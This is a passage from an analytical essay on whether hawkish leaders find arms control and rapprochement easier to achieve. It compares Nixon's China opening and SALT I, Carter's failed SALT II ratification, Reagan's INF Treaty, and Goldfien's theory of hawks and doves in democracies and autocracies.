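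Republicans were ready to attack Democrats over China. In June 1968 Marvin Liebman, secretary of the main China lobby organisation, wrote that he hoped China would become a partisan issue, which the lobby had prevented for fifteen years. Liebman's side gave Nixon's campaign a draft speech accusing Democrats such as Humphrey of catering to an "influential leftist minority". Nixon wrote "Good" on it but did not use it. In the 1954 campaign he had blamed Democrats for China's fall to communism, and in 1961 he had accused Kennedy's administration of "defeatist talk". Had Humphrey won in 1968, Nixon would have been free to make such attacks again.

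*Another Nixon*, published in The Harvard Crimson during Nixon's visit, imagines that Humphrey is president and has gone to Beijing instead. The defeated Nixon tells a television reporter that he suggested the policy in 1967 and has no quarrel with it. He objects to the style, because Humphrey went to a communist capital instead of a neutral site and sat through a revolutionary opera. The piece was a student joke, but Nixon's reaction in it was plausible. Since 70 per cent of the public wanted friendlier relations, the sensible criticism was that a weak president had given too much away.

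A Democratic president would have been most vulnerable to attack over Taiwan. In an August 1971 Harris poll, 26 per cent of Americans gave priority to relations with Beijing, 25 per cent to relations with Taiwan, and 29 per cent thought the two equally important. Nixon's staff had warned him in March that if he seemed to abandon Taiwan, the remnants of the China lobby might make a last effort to oppose him. Reagan was furious over the United Nations vote, and would have had no reason to hold back his criticism if Humphrey had been president.

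But none of this could have stopped Humphrey from going. The trip needed no vote, most of the public favoured it, and liberal Republicans would have found it awkward to oppose. He might have gone later, or made firmer promises to Taiwan and had to accept a vaguer communiqué as a result. That supports Kreps and colleagues' view that Humphrey would have had to give up more to make the trip. This is a guess, though, and much of the extra difficulty would have come from his being a Democrat.

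### Mao's liking for rightists

Mao's remark to Nixon that he liked rightists is the usual evidence that China also preferred to deal with a hawk. The remark came during banter in which Mao joked that he had voted for Nixon, and Nixon answered that Mao had voted for the lesser of two evils. Later that year, during negotiations with Japan's conservative government, Mao expressed the same preference for the right in Japan. He may have meant it, but it was also convenient to tell conservative visitors, and the earlier invitation to Mansfield suggests that he did not insist on dealing with the right.

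Goldfien argues that foreign leaders value an elected hawk's ability to sell a deal. This explanation requires those leaders to follow the other country's politics, as Zhou did. He used the term "China lobby" in interviews with American journalists, and the transcript records him nodding when Kissinger worried that a large delegation might antagonise opponents at home and that the lobby "might start up again".

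Kissinger gave Nixon a different reason in the April telephone call. He thought the Chinese had watched Nixon refuse to set a deadline for leaving Vietnam and concluded that he was tough enough to be worth dealing with. Kissinger was flattering Nixon, but the argument makes sense for a country that feared attack. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and Beijing wanted a counterweight to Moscow. If that was why Mao welcomed a hawk, the same reasoning would not apply to an arms limit between two rivals with no common enemy.

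Crean doubts that the Soviet threat mattered as much to the United States, because Nixon ordered the review of China policy a month before the border fighting. In his account, the threat explains China's decision and America's timing, but Nixon's lasting concern was how powerful China would become. Either way, both governments had strong reasons to talk that did not depend on mutual trust.

Nixon's opening to China did not try to limit weapons. In the polls Kafura collects, 76 per cent of Americans wanted an agreement with China on controlling nuclear arms, but days before Nixon landed only 22 per cent expected one. No agreement followed, so the public never had to decide whether to believe a Chinese promise about weapons, the decision on which a hawk's endorsement should matter most. Nixon also did not have to persuade senators to give up any American weapons, and most of the losses from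 the opening fell on Taiwan.

### Recognition under Carter

Nixon left office in 1974 without recognising Beijing, and his Republican successor, Gerald Ford, did not recognise it either. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. This required him to withdraw recognition from Taiwan and end the American defence treaty with it, a harder step than any Nixon had taken.

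Carter had more trouble at home than Nixon. Coyer describes the normalisation of 1977–1978 as divisive and traces the struggle with Congress that followed over Taiwan's status. In 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provided for continued arms sales to the island. This roughly fits the view that doves can complete an opening but meet more opposition at home. But Carter was abandoning an ally, and Congress had spent the decade asserting itself in foreign policy, so a Republican who took the same step in 1979 might have faced much of the same resistance.

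## Nixon's SALT I and Carter's SALT II

Unlike Nixon's trip to China, the agreements he signed in Moscow in May 1972 restricted American weapons and went to Congress for approval. Congress approved them almost unanimously. In 1979 Carter signed another agreement with the Soviet Union on the same kinds of weapons, but the Senate never voted on it. This contrast is some of the best evidence that doves face more political resistance to arms limits, though much else had also changed in those seven years.

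### What the agreements limited

SALT I and SALT II both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. SALT I consisted of the ABM Treaty, which allowed each side two sites for defensive missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. SALT II was meant to replace the freeze with a fuller agreement. Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on its outline at Vladivostok in 1974, and Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

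| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles (SALT I) | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles (SALT I) | 710 | 950 |
| Launchers for both, plus heavy bombers (SALT II) | 2,250 | 2,250 |

The United States led in two kinds of weapon that SALT I did not cover, which partly offset the treaty's seemingly lopsided ceilings. Henry Maar, in a chapter of Johns and Lerner's *The Cold War at Home and Abroad* (2018), notes that the United States kept nearly three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union. It was also ahead in MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. SALT II did limit MIRVs. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the ceiling agreed at Vladivostok as 1,320 MIRV systems on each side.

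### How Nixon sold SALT I

By January 1972 the White House was hearing that no more than 20 senators would oppose an agreement, but Nixon was still nervous about the right. On 19 May, just before leaving for Moscow, he and Kissinger briefed congressional leaders. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state and a formidable defence hawk, was furious. Afterwards Nixon told Kissinger that he could not come home to find "the hawks as enemies", and wondered aloud whether he wanted a deal at all, according to the Office of the Historian's transcript, *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Kreps and colleagues report that he told Kissinger by telephone the same day that the priority until they got back was "to talk to the hawks".

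Nixon put the plan in writing the next day. In the White House's *Memorandum for Al Haig* (1972), addressed to Kissinger's deputy, he warned of "a massive right-wing revolt" and asked for a team to approach conservative senators one at a time, before they made up their minds. He named Jackson, Barry Goldwater and John Tower, among others, and wanted the physicist Edward Teller to lobby for the agreement. He thought even his vice-president, Spiro Agnew, needed persuading. Haig was to assure them all that the president was not being taken in, that the military supported the agreement, and that Nixon would press ahead as fast as possible with every new weapon it did not cover.

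Nixon's signature alone was not enough to reassure other hawks. He had spent 25 years building his reputation as one, and he still thought conservatives would want to hear from the generals. But his party had few alternatives. During the summit, Haig told Kissinger that the Republican right would cause real difficulties but had "nowhere else to go".

At the last minute Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also demanded new weapons in return for their support. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase other parts of the defence budget. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *SALT's Rise and Fall* (2012), concludes from memos of the time that Laird and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on this kind of spending. Laird told the Senate Armed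 Services Committee that "peace cannot be bought cheaply".

Jackson complained that SALT I left the Soviet Union with four times as much missile payload, the total weight its missiles could carry. Kissinger sent Haig a rebuttal from the summit trip in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He argued that the Soviet lead would have grown faster without an agreement, and that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". This answered Jackson well, but it also meant that the Interim Agreement restrained the United States very little.

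Jackson proposed an amendment rather than trying to defeat SALT I. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. According to an account in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration accepted the principle of equal numbers after Jackson dropped a tougher proposal, which threatened to abandon the agreement if Moscow began a huge build-up. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 to 35 on 14 September (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). Richard Perle, who worked for Jackson, recalls in WGBH's *Senator Jackson's Understanding of the SALT I Treaty* that Jackson thought the Interim Agreement was poor and voted for it only once the amendment was in place.

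The Senate approved both the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement by 88 votes to 2. The House had already passed the Interim Agreement by 329 to 7, and it accepted the Senate's amended version by 308 to 4, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*.

### Why the concessions cost Nixon little

Nixon had asked for more money for Trident in his 1973 budget before the Moscow agreements existed. Kissinger later said that the weapons the administration promised the Joint Chiefs were ones it was "determined to do anyway". These promises were side payments in form, but a hawkish president conceded almost nothing by making them, because he would have spent the money without a treaty. After the votes, the administration also purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please hawks. Kreps and colleagues note that the purge also suited the administration's own inclinations.

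The Jackson amendment burdened Nixon even less, because it constrained whoever negotiated the next agreement. Krepon thinks Jackson intended this (*The Jackson Amendment*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The wording was so hard to oppose that it was bound to pass, and it made Jackson the judge of whether a future president had met the standard. Jackson was accepting a promise that someone would fix the agreement later, and he probably would not have accepted one from a president he thought soft.

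Nixon also gave up little in the ABM Treaty, because he probably could not have built the defences it ruled out. His missile defence programme had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, with Jackson leading the argument for it, and Kissinger complained that the fight got harder every year. Nixon told Haig that the deal served American interests because Congress would not pay for a continued arms race in either defensive or offensive missiles.

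Nixon's private remarks cast some doubt on the idea that the public can learn something about a rival from a hawk's willingness to sign. Maar reports that during the talks in 1971, Nixon said the agreement "wasn't worth a damn" and that he was mostly using it to placate his critics. He wanted to run on peace in 1972 and "go all out" on defence after the election. A voter who reasoned that Nixon would never sign unless the Russians could be trusted would have misread him, though the mistake would still have helped Nixon. He signed because of the election and because Congress was reluctant to buy missiles, and a dove could have had the same reasons.

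### How Carter came to look like a dove

In his inaugural address in January 1977 Carter spoke of moving towards "the elimination of all nuclear weapons from this Earth". Within days he asked his defence secretary, Harold Brown, to study a deep cut. He reduced planned defence spending, and later that year he cancelled the B-1, the bomber Nixon had promised the Joint Chiefs. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, called the cancellation "politically costly", because people took it as proof that Carter was soft on defence and disarming without asking for anything in return. The treaties that handed the Panama Canal to Panama reinforced that impression.

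In *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a RAND Corporation paper on how the administration handled the treaty, Platt (1982) also cites the decisions to end production of the Minuteman III missile, withdraw troops from Korea and not deploy the neutron bomb. He also thinks choosing Paul Warnke as chief negotiator did lasting damage. Warnke's critics said he would not be tough enough with the Soviets, and the Senate confirmed him by only 58 votes to 40 before the talks had resumed. The votes against him were six more than the 34 needed to block a treaty.

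Carter's record was less dovish than his reputation. In a speech late in 1979, he pointed out that real defence spending had risen moderately in each of the previous four years, and that he had promised America's NATO allies growth of about 3 per cent a year. But by then senators had been hearing about his cancellation of the B-1 bomber for more than two years.

Carter's wish for deeper cuts also delayed the treaty. Ford had left him a nearly complete agreement, but in March 1977 Carter set it aside and sent Moscow a more ambitious proposal. The Soviets rejected it, and the treaty he eventually signed rested largely on the Vladivostok terms. Platt believes the two sides came close to finishing in the autumn of 1977. If so, Carter's dovishness may have hurt SALT II most by delaying it until relations with Moscow had soured, a separate problem from whether senators trusted him. But Jackson,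 a hawk, shares some of the blame. The March proposal included several of his recommendations, partly in the hope of winning his vote, and critics then used it as a benchmark that made every later draft look like a retreat.

### The search for an endorser

In the spring of 1979 Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 40 senators strongly in favour of SALT II, 10 leaning that way, 30 opposed or likely to be, and 20 undecided, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. Even if Carter kept all those leaning his way, he needed 17 of the 20 undecided to reach the 67 votes required for approval. Few of them knew the subject well. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that most senators had no time to become experts on everything and looked for "somebody you can trust".

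The administration courted Jackson first. Vance promised to meet Jackson's arms control subcommittee every two weeks, and Carter kept Edward Rowny, a general whom Jackson favoured, on the negotiating team as the representative of the Joint Chiefs. But Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The treaty had the equal ceilings that Jackson's own amendment demanded, but equal numbers alone evidently did not satisfy him.

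Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, looked more promising. He had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties, and Platt thinks that eight to ten moderate Republicans might have followed him on SALT II. But in 1978 Carter had campaigned for Baker's Democratic opponent, who attacked Baker over his Panama vote. In the spring of 1979 Baker offered to mediate between the White House and sceptical senators, and the administration turned him down. He was also preparing to run for president. In May two of Carter's aides predicted that Baker would look for a way to support the treaty while exacting "a huge and well-publicized price" from the administration. Baker came out against the treaty on 27 June.

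That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for knowing the military. A White House memo of January 1979 described him as possibly one of the only senators who could effectively answer Jackson. Kreps and colleagues' scores for senators' overall ideology put Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator, which seems odd for a hawkish endorser. But the scores draw on votes on every subject, so they are a poor guide to his position on defence, where other senators clearly followed his lead.

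### Nunn's price

Nunn had doubts about some of SALT II's terms and about whether the United States could detect cheating. His main concern was the defence budget, which he thought Carter had neglected. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, he argued that military trends were adverse and that the budget spent too much on personnel and too little on investment. When hearings on the treaty began in July 1979, he said he could support it in return for a large increase in defence spending. On 2 August he and two colleagues wrote to Carter asking for real growth of at least 4 to 5 per cent a year, rather than Carter's 3 per cent.

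Small differences in annual growth compound. Time put proposed defence outlays for 1980 at $122.7 billion. From that base, growth of 5 per cent a year instead of 3 would add about $41 billion over five years, after inflation, and growth of 4 per cent would add about $20 billion.

Unlike Nixon, Carter did not want to spend the money. He publicly resisted Nunn's demand on 27 July, and through the autumn he was unhappy at the prospect of spending more than the Pentagon had requested. Inflation was high, and the White House feared it would appear to be buying votes. The increase could also lose him votes on the left. In March three liberal senators, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, had urged him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up arms outside the treaty.

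Kissinger, by then out of office, added to the pressure on Carter. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* sums up his answer on whether the Senate should approve SALT II as "Yes, but". He wanted Congress to authorise a bigger defence programme before it voted on the treaty, because afterwards Moscow would say that the increase broke the spirit of the agreement. This was a firmer commitment than Congress had demanded from Nixon. He also objected that the treaty let the Soviets keep 308 heavy missiles of a kind the United States could not build, although, as Time noted, that imbalance came from agreements he had directed himself.

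Carter conceded part of the increase in early October and announced growth of about 4 per cent on 12 December. Nunn was not fully satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's slipping military position. Carter proposed early meetings in reply and said he was confident they could find common ground for prompt ratification. He later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises on defence.

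Kreps and colleagues regard this as an example of the ratification premium. They argue that Nixon had to satisfy only the Joint Chiefs, whereas Carter satisfied the Chiefs and then faced a demand from Nunn for more than they wanted. The claim about Nunn is open to question, because Time reported that the Chiefs were also recommending growth of 5 per cent. Nunn may have been enforcing the Chiefs' demand more than adding to it. The more reliable difference between the two presidents is that Nixon wanted the weapons he promised, while Carter had to be pushed for five months to offer money he did not want to spend.

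### The brigade, the hostages and Afghanistan

At the end of August 1979, the public learned that American officials were arguing over whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was a combat unit. The troops had been on the island since the missile crisis of 1962. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whose history of the debate Kreps and colleagues draw on, thinks the episode stalled SALT II's momentum. It delayed the hearings and reduced confidence in Carter. It also looked like an intelligence failure, which made senators worry more about detecting Soviet violations.

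Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and its staff in early November. The seizure had no bearing on whether the Soviet Union would comply with the treaty, so any harm to SALT II must have come through Carter's standing. The Iranian revolution had earlier affected the treaty more directly, because the CIA lost the bases from which it monitored Soviet missile tests. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat who otherwise favored SALT, said he would oppose the treaty unless he was convinced that the United States could verify it. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in November by 9 votes to 6. In December the Armed Services Committee issued a report by Jackson condemning the treaty. Nunn voted against releasing the report, and observers thought he was leaning towards ratification.

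Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay consideration of the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

### Whether the treaty was doomed

Caldwell concludes that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in "middle to late August". Time's coverage from early August supports this. The magazine wrote that the treaty's chances had become "perceptibly brighter" and that the main question had shifted from whether it would pass to what defence measures would go with it. A Carter aide told the magazine, "We'll work out the dollars if that will get the treaty."

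Rowny disagreed. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, he says that supporters had about 55 votes and that the treaty had been "dead in the water for several months" before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Rowny had resigned rather than support the treaty, so he had reason to think it unsound and unpopular. But his figure is not far from the 50 given by Cranston, a senator who was trying to pass it.

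The Senate calendar is stronger evidence against Caldwell than Rowny is. The hearings broke off in early August for the summer recess, and the committee did not report the treaty until November. Nunn had just stated his condition for supporting it, and Carter had refused. For the Senate to approve SALT II in August, Carter would have had to concede within about three weeks more or less what he took until December to offer. Caldwell may be right about the mood in August, but the Senate could not have voted then.

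Public support had also been falling before the brigade became news. Platt cites NBC News/Associated Press polls in which 72 per cent favoured the treaty in April 1979, 50 per cent in July and 43 per cent in September. He also cites a March 1979 poll in which a large majority of Americans had no real knowledge of the treaty's provisions, so many of these opinions were probably shallow. Still, the brigade, the hostages and Afghanistan cannot have caused the 22-point fall between April and July.

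On balance, SALT II was in trouble but not doomed. If Carter had made his December offer in July, Nunn might well have endorsed the treaty before the worst news arrived. Even then, Carter would have needed nearly all of the undecided senators, and Nunn's endorsement would not have guaranteed their votes.

### What else had changed since 1972

The terms explain little of the difference. SALT II was broader and harder to understand, and its limits on new types of weapons, such as cruise missiles, worried people who wanted to build them. But its ceilings, the most visible measure, were better for the United States. In 1972 Congress had accepted lower missile ceilings than the Soviet Union's. SALT II set equal ceilings and, as Kissinger acknowledged, would have forced Moscow to scrap 250 launchers and bombers.

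Soviet conduct and the American mood probably mattered more. Nixon signed SALT I during a thaw that he had helped to create. By 1979 the Soviet Union had intervened in the Horn of Africa and continued to build up its missile forces, and many Americans felt that détente, the policy of relaxing tensions, had brought them little. The country increasingly wanted superiority, which made a treaty based on equality harder to sell. According to Platt, only 8 per cent of the public wanted to spend more on defence in 1969, compared with 32 per cent in 1978 and 51 per cent in 1981.

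SALT I contributed to Carter's difficulties with SALT II. Krepon argues that Nixon's White House manipulated the officials and senators it needed in 1972, and that their resentment carried over to SALT II. The White House also oversold the agreements. Laird told the Senate that they brought closer a world in which peace was "a universal practice". Platt, by contrast, thinks Carter should have copied Nixon's salesmanship. Carter's officials tended to present SALT II as no worse than SALT I and a step towards something better, which drew attention to its faults and bored the liberals who should have championed it. Both may be right, since the claims that helped Nixon win his votes also led to the disappointment that Carter inherited.

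Platt argues more broadly that SALT II failed largely because Carter's administration was politically inept, and he contrasts it with the Democratic administrations of Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson as well as with Nixon's. The snub to Baker and officials' eight-month delay in answering a simple request from Glenn about verification both support this argument, and a more skilful dove might have avoided them.

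Kreps and colleagues cite the nearly finished agreement Ford left behind as a sign that SALT II would not necessarily have run into trouble under every president. That is limited evidence, because the Senate never voted on Ford's version. A Republican in 1979 would have faced the same Soviet Union and probably the same calls for a larger defence budget. But he would have been more likely to want the larger budget, and fewer Republican senators would have gained from defeating him. The comparison therefore supports the view that hawks get arms limits approved more easily, but it does not show how much of Carter's difficulty came from his reputation rather than his party or timing.

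### How SALT II lasted without a vote

Although the Senate never approved SALT II, both sides largely kept to it. Reagan had called for scrapping the treaty and starting again, and 64 per cent of Americans agreed with him in a Harris poll taken soon after the 1980 election. Yet Platt, writing in December 1982, found that Reagan's administration was adhering to its terms, and EBSCO's *SALT II Is Signed* also notes that both countries observed the treaty in practice. Reagan kept to its limits until 1986, when he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them. By then they had outlasted their intended term, since the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even with Senate approval. Reagan gave up little by observing the limits, because he could still build up American nuclear forces.

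## Reagan, Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan attacked SALT II while running for president in 1980, and seven years later he signed the INF Treaty, the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. No other arms limit fits the saying that only Nixon could go to China so well. But Reagan had help that Nixon and Carter lacked, because Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to give up far more than he got.

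The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) gives the number each side destroyed.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

Each side could at first make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. American inspectors were also based at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviets assembled the SS-20, their main intermediate-range missile. Soviet inspectors were based at a Pershing missile plant in Utah. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2019.

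The treaty cut less than those totals suggest. Senator Alan Cranston, who had counted votes for SALT II, put the reduction at 4 per cent of the superpowers' nuclear warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Reagan kept his new bombers, submarines and long-range missiles. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a moderate hawk signs only shallow cuts, and by Cranston's measure the INF Treaty's cuts were fairly shallow.

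### From Carter's missiles to Reagan's signature

The policy began under Carter. In December 1979 NATO responded to the SS-20s, which threatened Western Europe, with a two-track plan. Thomas Graham, an American arms control official, explains in ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, that the allies gave negotiations four years. If talks failed, the United States would begin deploying 572 of its own missiles in Europe in the autumn of 1983, a mix of Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles.

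On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option". He would cancel the American deployment if Moscow scrapped its intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets would have to give up hundreds of missiles already in the field, while the American missiles hadn't arrived yet. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had recommended a bold plan "to capture world opinion". Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, thought zero could not be a basis for negotiation. According to Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Echoes of a Treaty Ratification Past* (2010), Richard Perle, who had moved from Henry Jackson's staff to the Pentagon, helped to draft the proposal, confident that nobody could negotiate it.

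For several years Perle was right. In 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise in which the United States would give up the Pershing IIs but could deploy cruise missiles. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* describes how Perle and Weinberger persuaded Reagan not to give up the Pershings. The Kremlin also rejected the compromise. When the first American missiles reached Europe in late 1983, the Soviets walked out, and the talks stopped for more than a year.

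Reagan reached no arms treaty in his first term, although in January 1985 he looked hawkish enough to have sold almost any agreement to the public.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but they disagreed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for missile defences. Even Reagan might have failed to sell that bargain at home. A few months later, a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told the Soviet military chief, Marshal Akhromeev, that Congress would never have ratified it.

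After Reykjavik, Gorbachev insisted on settling intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons and missile defence as a package. In February 1987 he dropped that condition, and the INF talks began to make progress. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

### The revolt on the right

Four days before the signing, Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, and Richard Viguerie, a conservative fundraiser, announced an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance". Phillips called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda" and a weak man with a strong wife and staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. In January Phillips's group paid for a newspaper advertisement comparing Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Unredacted's *The Conservative Caucus in 1988 Reagan is Chamberlain* (2010)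 reproduces the advertisement.

Unease about the treaty went beyond activists. Of the six Republicans running to succeed Reagan, only Vice President George Bush fully supported it. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, hedged, and the other four, including Haig, opposed it.

Most Republican voters didn't share these doubts. Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse* cites a poll in which 62 per cent of all adults and 63 per cent of Republicans liked the treaty. Another found support among 77 per cent of likely Republican voters in Iowa and 74 per cent in New Hampshire, the first states to vote for a nominee. We'd expect this if Reagan's reputation reassured conservatives, but also if Republicans simply trusted a Republican president.

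The activists' choice of insults is some evidence that Reagan's reputation mattered. They could hardly say he had always been soft on communism, so they said his wife and advisers were controlling him. They also had limited standing to accuse him of betrayal. Viguerie had backed two other candidates for the 1980 nomination, and Phillips had been complaining about Reagan for years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* pointed out.

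Richard Nixon and Kissinger, who were harder to dismiss, both criticised the deal in 1987. Kissinger set out his reasons that October in Newsweek. The Reagan Library (2023) has digitised the article from Reagan's files, where it is kept with a note in which a former national security adviser called it compelling. Kissinger feared that removing the missiles would "decouple" America's defence from Europe's, because Soviet conventional forces outnumbered NATO's and Europeans would doubt that an American president would fire missiles from American soil to protect them. He complained that the most conservative administration since the war now sounded like the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Yet he thought the Senate had to approve the treaty, because European voters would no longer accept the missiles.

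Reagan's record did little to persuade these two. This is consistent with the theory, because they did not rely on a president for information about Soviet motives or the defence of Europe.

When the Senate considered the treaty, hawks who might have led the opposition supported it or held back. Perle and Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, testified for ratification. Weinberger, who had just left the Pentagon after losing a series of arguments over arms control, chose not to oppose it. But Perle and Kirkpatrick argued mainly that rejection would damage America's alliances and standing, which a Democratic president's supporters could also have argued.

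Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, led the resistance to the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* reports that senators defeated ten attempts to change the text, none of which won more than 26 votes. On 27 May 1988 they approved the treaty by 93 to 5, when even optimists had expected about ten votes against. The five opponents were Helms, three other Republicans and Ernest Hollings, a conservative Democrat. Howard Baker, who had opposed SALT II as Republican leader, was by then Reagan's chief of staff and took the ratification papers to Moscow.

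Reagan did make one visible concession, to supporters of arms control. His administration had reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests of SDI weapons, so Democrats attached a condition to the Senate's approval of the INF Treaty that barred presidents from changing the Senate's understanding of a treaty without its consent. In return, they pushed the vote through before Reagan's summit in Moscow. Sam Nunn had made Carter promise a larger defence budget, but nobody made Reagan do so, perhaps because he had already spent so much on defence.

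### Goldfien's theory of hawks and doves

Hawks may find it easier to make peace, but Gorbachev was a dove, and he did at least as much as Reagan to end the Cold War. Goldfien tries to explain both with electoral accountability, voters' power to reward or punish a leader.

A hawk's credibility is valuable in a democracy because the leader has to convince the public. A dovish autocrat can make peace without convincing the public, so lacking that credibility matters little and the autocrat can act on the wish to cooperate. Goldfien summarises the argument in a two-by-two table of each type's advantage in achieving rapprochement. The names used here come from his discussion.

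| | Democratic leader | Autocratic leader |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Low (Carter) | High (Gorbachev, Sadat) |
| Hawk | High (Reagan, Begin) | Low (Assad of Syria) |

Goldfien uses the same reasoning to argue that foreign leaders prefer to deal with hawks from democracies. Someone negotiating with an autocracy should prefer a dove, because the main doubt is whether the autocratic leader wants a deal. A foreign dove also makes the democratic public less suspicious, an effect researchers have tested in survey experiments. The best pairing is therefore a hawk from a democracy and a dove from an autocracy. Goldfien presents these as tendencies and accepts that other pairings can succeed.

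Some autocrats answer to a party or an army. Goldfien replies that such elites usually know foreign affairs well, so they would learn little from a hawk's signature on a deal. But even well-informed elites might turn on a leader who makes concessions. Soviet officers bitterly criticised Gorbachev's concessions, and hardliners tried to overthrow him in 1991. Islamist soldiers assassinated Anwar Sadat in 1981, two years after he made peace with Israel. An autocratic dove has more freedom than an elected one but may take a greater personal risk.

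#### Reagan and Gorbachev

Goldfien classifies leaders by what they believed before the rapprochement began. Reagan had built his career on anti-communism and run against Gerald Ford in 1976 as a critic of détente. Before he took power, Gorbachev thought the invasion of Afghanistan was a mistake and was calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons.

Once in office, Gorbachev removed Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister, and promoted people who favoured cooperation. Elected doves, by contrast, often appoint hawks to protect themselves. Goldfien finds no evidence that Reagan worried whether the Soviet public would accept a deal. Reagan was more interested in Gorbachev himself. When Gorbachev proposed nuclear reductions, some officials wanted to call it a publicity stunt, but Reagan preferred to work out the details and see whether he meant it.

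The evidence that Gorbachev wanted a hawk as his partner is weaker. Nixon urged him in July 1986 to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish successor. After Reagan died in 2004, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". This may not reflect what Gorbachev thought during the negotiations, because people are generous in obituaries and he knew by then how things had turned out.

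A February 1987 memo by Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev is better evidence, and it supports a somewhat different conclusion. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev argued for dropping the package mainly because of American politics. In his view, right-wingers dominated the administration, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and Moscow would need major new initiatives to get any agreement before Reagan left office. Yakovlev was paying close attention to Reagan's position at home, as Goldfien's theory predicts. But he treated American hawks as a reason to offer more, rather than as a guarantee that Washington would keep its side of the bargain.

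Public approval of Reagan's Soviet policy rose when he began to negotiate seriously, whereas approval of Carter's had fallen as he sought cooperation. Goldfien attributes the difference to the two presidents' reputations. But the Soviet Union was behaving very differently in the two periods, and Americans' views of it changed in response. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, the share who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" fell from 55 per cent in about 1984 to 49 per cent just before Reagan and Gorbachev first met in November 1985, and to 32 per cent in December 1987. In another poll that month, 66 per cent viewed Gorbachev favourably, so some of the trust that helped the treaty through came from him.

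#### Begin and Sadat

Menachem Begin, a former underground militia commander whose views the CIA described as hard-line, became Israel's prime minister in 1977. Sadat had ruled Egypt as a dictator since 1970 and had sent peace feelers almost from the start. In November 1977 he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament. The Camp David accords followed in 1978. Under a peace treaty signed in 1979, Israel returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt, and Egypt established normal relations with Israel.

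Begin's reputation seems to have helped him at home. A historian cited by Goldfien found that Israelis generally thought the concessions must be unavoidable if a man with Begin's beliefs had accepted them. Shortly before the parliamentary vote, 75 per cent supported the accords. Sadat had hoped for this kind of influence. In 1975, before Begin's election, he complained that Israel had no leader who could guide the public. Sadat paid little attention to Egyptian opinion. Police broke up student protests against his Jerusalem trip, and he carried on after several foreign ministers and senior aides resigned.

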